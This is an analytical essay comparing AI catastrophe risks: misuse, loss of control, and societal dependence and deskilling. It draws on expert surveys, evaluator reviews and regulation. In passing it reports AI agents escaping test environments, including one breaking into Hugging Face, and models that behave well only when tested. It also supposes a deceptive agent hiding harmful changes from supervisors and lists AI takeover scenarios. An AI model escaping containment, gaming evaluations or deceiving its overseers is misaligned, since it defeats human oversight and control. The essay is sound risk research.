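Extinction is hard to cause by accident. People live in very different places and conditions, so Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. Such a failure is easier to explain when something intelligent is working against people's defences. A terrorist could release a virus in several cities at once, and a hostile AI system could sabotage repairs. Engineers fixing a data centre after an accidental failure have no opponent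 trying to stop them. This is a strong reason to think that misuse and loss of control are more likely to end in extinction than deskilling or an outage.

Dependence could still lead to an existential catastrophe if people permanently lost their influence over society. But this possibility rests mainly on the argument for gradual disempowerment, which some researchers would put in the middle column.

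A slow harm gives people more time to respond, but only if they notice it, and a lost skill can stay hidden until the AI stops working.

In all three columns, there is good evidence of small harms but not of harms close to a catastrophe in scale. For misuse, Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in real cyberattacks. They also report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those tests did not show that the models would help, which would be much stronger evidence.

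Evidence for the risk of losing control of AI has grown quickly. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) notes that in 2026, AI agents from more than one developer acted outside their test environments, including an OpenAI model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. These incidents show that containment can fail, but none came close to a catastrophe.

Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. The evaluator METR assessed this claim in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out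 misalignment". If METR is right, the risk could rise as models improve, even if nothing else gets worse.

Tests may also miss the problem. Bengio and colleagues say it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a model could behave well only during tests.

Testing for lost skills is simpler in principle, because an employer can switch off the AI and see how staff perform. But we can't learn much from a test of endoscopists about what would happen to a country. Bengio and colleagues separate risks with documented harms from risks that are more uncertain but could be severe. Skill loss belongs in the first group when it affects individuals, but in the second as a danger to whole societies, because the evidence for that danger consists of models and arguments.

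### What researchers said about separate scenarios

An early attempt to compare scenarios dates from August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to say how likely each of these was to have been the cause:

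- a single hostile AI system took over the world;
- several AI systems sought influence and eventually took it from people;
- AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people wanted, and people permanently lost some influence;
- AI made a war between people much worse or caused one that would not otherwise have happened;
- somebody misused AI on purpose.

The median estimate for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The median respondent gave the first three, which all involve misaligned AI, a combined 50%. Respondents disagreed widely, and for every scenario at least one gave a probability of 70% or more.

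No scenario was about lost skills, failed services or food. The war scenario overlaps with unintended war, and permanent loss of influence resembles gradual disempowerment. Some respondents who chose "other" may have been thinking of dependence, but most of the scenarios they described there had never been written up publicly.

The survey also covered only existential catastrophes. A famine that killed 50 million people would not have counted if the world recovered, yet this is the kind of disaster that dependence on AI could most plausibly make worse. The definition was also confusing, because, as a reader pointed out, it seemed to include a nuclear war that better AI would have prevented. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had intended this, but accepted that respondents might not have realised it.

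The largest surveys have asked AI researchers in general, not safety specialists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and asked each of them one of three similar questions about extinction. Those who got the broadest question estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

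This cannot be right, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, and the most likely explanation is that naming a cause made it seem more probable. Naming dependence in a question might also have raised people's estimates of it. Nobody included such a question, so there is no estimate for dependence to compare with the widely quoted one for loss of control.

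*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning the arguments makes people more worried, or because worried people have more reason to learn them.

Professional forecasters tend to give lower risk estimates than specialists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, put it at about 0.4%.

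### The newest estimates

Saeri and colleagues provide the best comparison so far because they used the same scale for 24 risks. They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Between rounds, they saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own answers.

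The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe (95% confidence interval 15% to 28%). They gave almost the same figure to "dangerous capabilities", a category that covers misuse, misalignment and accidents. If governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, the experts' estimates would fall from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17% to 9% for misaligned AI.

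"Overreliance and unsafe use" came 20th out of 24 for average severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own field, or may care about harms that the severity scale does not fully capture. The five-year limit probably also explains part of the gap, because if a profession takes 40 years to lose a skill through retirement, hardly any of the damage will have happened by 2030.

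The category also covers things as different as emotional attachment to chatbots, trusting AI in a medical emergency and the weakening of social ties. A separate category, loss of human agency, covers handing key decisions to AI and becoming "cognitively enfeebled". Neither category is specifically about professionals forgetting how to do their jobs. None of the 24 categories is about a food shortage or a long failure of essential services, though "multi-agent risks" includes failures that spread from one AI system to another.

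Other structural risks got much higher estimates than overreliance. Concentration of power was given an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe, and competition between AI developers or states was given 17%. With practical precautions, the estimate for inequality and unemployment was 11%, slightly above the one for misaligned AI. People could therefore cite this study to argue that structural risks are as serious as loss of control, or that overreliance is a minor problem.

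The low threshold for financial losses makes these comparisons less informative than they look. One respondent pointed out that if a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 were out of work for a year, the loss would reach $100 billion and count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole were doing well. An engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would also count as catastrophic. The percentages show how likely the experts thought each risk was to cross the threshold, but they don't measure how far past it the harm might go.

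The experts may also have been too pessimistic. Some had volunteered, they rated severity only for risks in their own fields, and they had no record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues note that estimates from forecasting tournaments are far lower, at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though those estimates cover only events that kill at least 800 million people.

Experts also rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance, but gave agriculture and manufacturing fairly low vulnerability ratings for most AI risks. Agriculture's low rating in 2025 fits the low use of AI on farms, but it is weak evidence of what will happen if farmers come to depend on AI.

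*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its panel considered cybercrime losses, whether large economies would become authoritarian, and harm "directly caused by AI". That phrase fits harm from a weapon or a rogue system better than harm from dependence. If patients died because nurses could not cope with an AI outage, forecasters might disagree about whether AI had directly caused the deaths. It would be clearer to ask forecasters how likely an AI outage of more than a month is to cause at least a million deaths.

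### Which risks deserve more attention?

People who want more work on lost skills argue that the harm is already visible and that safety researchers are ignoring it. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. More than 2,000 were about AI safety. Only ten were about threats to thinking and mental health, and none dealt with deskilling. Documents that seven leading AI developers published about their models between 2022 and 2025 showed a similar pattern.

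Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons, though they say the list relies heavily on their own perception. Companies concentrate on risks that the law covers and that might put customers off. Researchers can spot hate speech or instructions for a weapon in a single answer, but they would have to follow someone over many conversations to see a skill fade. Universities often study whatever the AI industry is working on.

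Their count shows that papers at AI conferences rarely discuss deskilling, but other fields do study it. The colonoscopy studies appeared in medical journals, and aviation researchers have worked on the problem for decades. The count may also have missed papers that describe deskilling in words the search didn't include. Still, the people who build AI systems are unlikely to design them to protect users' skills if their own field hardly discusses the subject.

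Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes critics who argue that speculative scenarios of future disasters distract people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and violations of privacy and labour rights. Their argument supports work on deskilling as a present harm, but it counts against treating deskilling as a route to catastrophe, because that route is at least as speculative as the scenarios they criticise.

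People who put misuse and misalignment first can reply that slow harms rarely threaten extinction and leave time to change course. A pilot who has lost some skill can retrain, for example, while a world that has lost control of a superintelligent system might not get a second attempt. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes the debate about extinction as generally revolving around two routes, accidents and misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals, and dependence is not one of them.

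The strength of this reply depends on whether people would use the extra time. One expert in Saeri and colleagues' study expected loss of human agency to be badly neglected over the next five years, even though those years might include all the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Practice without AI is a fairly safe measure to adopt early, because it would be useful in an ordinary power cut even if the larger fears proved wrong.

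An extra researcher can reduce the total danger more by working on a smaller risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misalignment is 20 times as dangerous as dependence but already gets 200 times as much research, and that doubling the research on either risk would reduce it by the same percentage. An extra researcher would then reduce the total danger ten times as much by working on dependence. The result would reverse if misalignment were more than 200 times as dangerous, and someone who counts extinction as the loss of every future generation might well think it is.

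### How the risks make one another worse

A loss of skill could also make misuse and loss of control more dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap usually seems to grow because AI improves, but it would also grow if people's ability declined. It can't be measured because nobody has a common unit for the two abilities.

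Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's software makes 100 harmful changes a year, and skilled supervisors catch 90 of them. If those supervisors lose some of their skill and catch only 80, the number that get through doubles from 10 to 20. The loss could be worse if the agent hid what it did. The people in Beck and colleagues' experiment missed most of the errors that took expertise to spot, and a deceptive agent would presumably avoid simple mistakes.

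Dependence also makes it harder to stop a system that has gone wrong. One expert in Saeri and colleagues' study feared that people would rely so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that they could not "just turn it off". A government might hesitate to shut down a model it knew was dangerous if hospitals and power companies could not run without it.

Fragile services would also make an attack worse. To disrupt ten water companies with separate control systems, an attacker has to break into all ten, but a single break-in could be enough if the companies share one AI supplier. Staff who had forgotten how to run the pumps by hand would take longer to restore the supply. An attacker could also leave the system running and alter its advice, which would work best on people who no longer checked it.

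Progress on safety can increase dependence. Suppose a system fails on ten days a year. Staff stay in practice, and each failure does one unit of harm, so the average is ten units a year. Developers then improve the system until it fails on only one day in ten years. Staff come to trust it and stop practising, so when it does fail, the harm is 200 units. The average has risen to 20 units a year, even though failures are 100 times rarer. If the rare failure did only 50 units of harm, the average would fall to five, so better reliability is often worth having. But the harm would come all at once, and a single large failure is more likely to overwhelm a society than many small ones.

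Measures against misuse and loss of control can worsen dependence and supply failures. Allowing only a few vetted companies to offer powerful models would hinder terrorists, but it would also make more services depend on the same suppliers. Shutting down a model at the first sign of misalignment is a sensible precaution, but it would also cause an outage at any hospital that relies on the model. Developers and regulators could reduce this conflict by finding out in advance which essential services use a model and what those services would do without it.

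Being able to work without AI limits the damage from an attack or an accidental failure, and makes it easier to switch off a system that nobody can control. The low rating for overreliance understates the value of this ability, because part of the benefit is a lower risk from misuse and misalignment.

### What the rules cover

Rules for AI developers mostly deal with misuse and loss of control. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, helps developers of the most capable models show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to health, safety, rights and society. These could include deskilling or dependence, but developers have more freedom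 to decide that those risks do not qualify.

Companies' own safety frameworks are narrower. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025 and say that most such efforts remain voluntary. The 2025 versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for a model's ability to help people make weapons of mass destruction and for its ability to greatly speed up AI research. Google DeepMind's also covered manipulation and early signs of misalignment. None of the three set a threshold for how many hospitals could depend on a model or how much skill its users could lose.

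This is partly reasonable. Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it explains how to grow a dangerous virus, but not whether nurses will forget how to work by hand, because that depends on what hospitals do over many years.

Some measures by developers would help with more than one risk. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures and four risks, including weapons and the disruption of critical sectors. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% of the experts agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 62% to 87% said the same of independent audits before a model's release. The experts assumed that the law would require these measures and that developers would carry them out well. The survey did not cover deskilling. Incident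 reports could reveal that several services had failed because of the same model, but they would not give anyone practice at working without it.

The rules that come closest to addressing dependence, such as the backup requirements for banks and grid operators, apply to the organisations that use AI. They are mainly about keeping a service running. Only a few groups of professionals, such as airline pilots, have rules about practising by hand. When the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems take effect, the people who oversee those systems will have to be able to recognise automation bias. This would help them question a bad recommendation but would not teach them to do the job themselves.

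The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave most of the responsibility for AI risks to developers and governments. For overreliance, one expert gave more responsibility to the organisations that buy AI, because they can ignore even effective safeguards and often have reasons to. For example, a developer could add a practice mode to its product, but a hospital that bought the product would still have to give its nurses time to use that mode.
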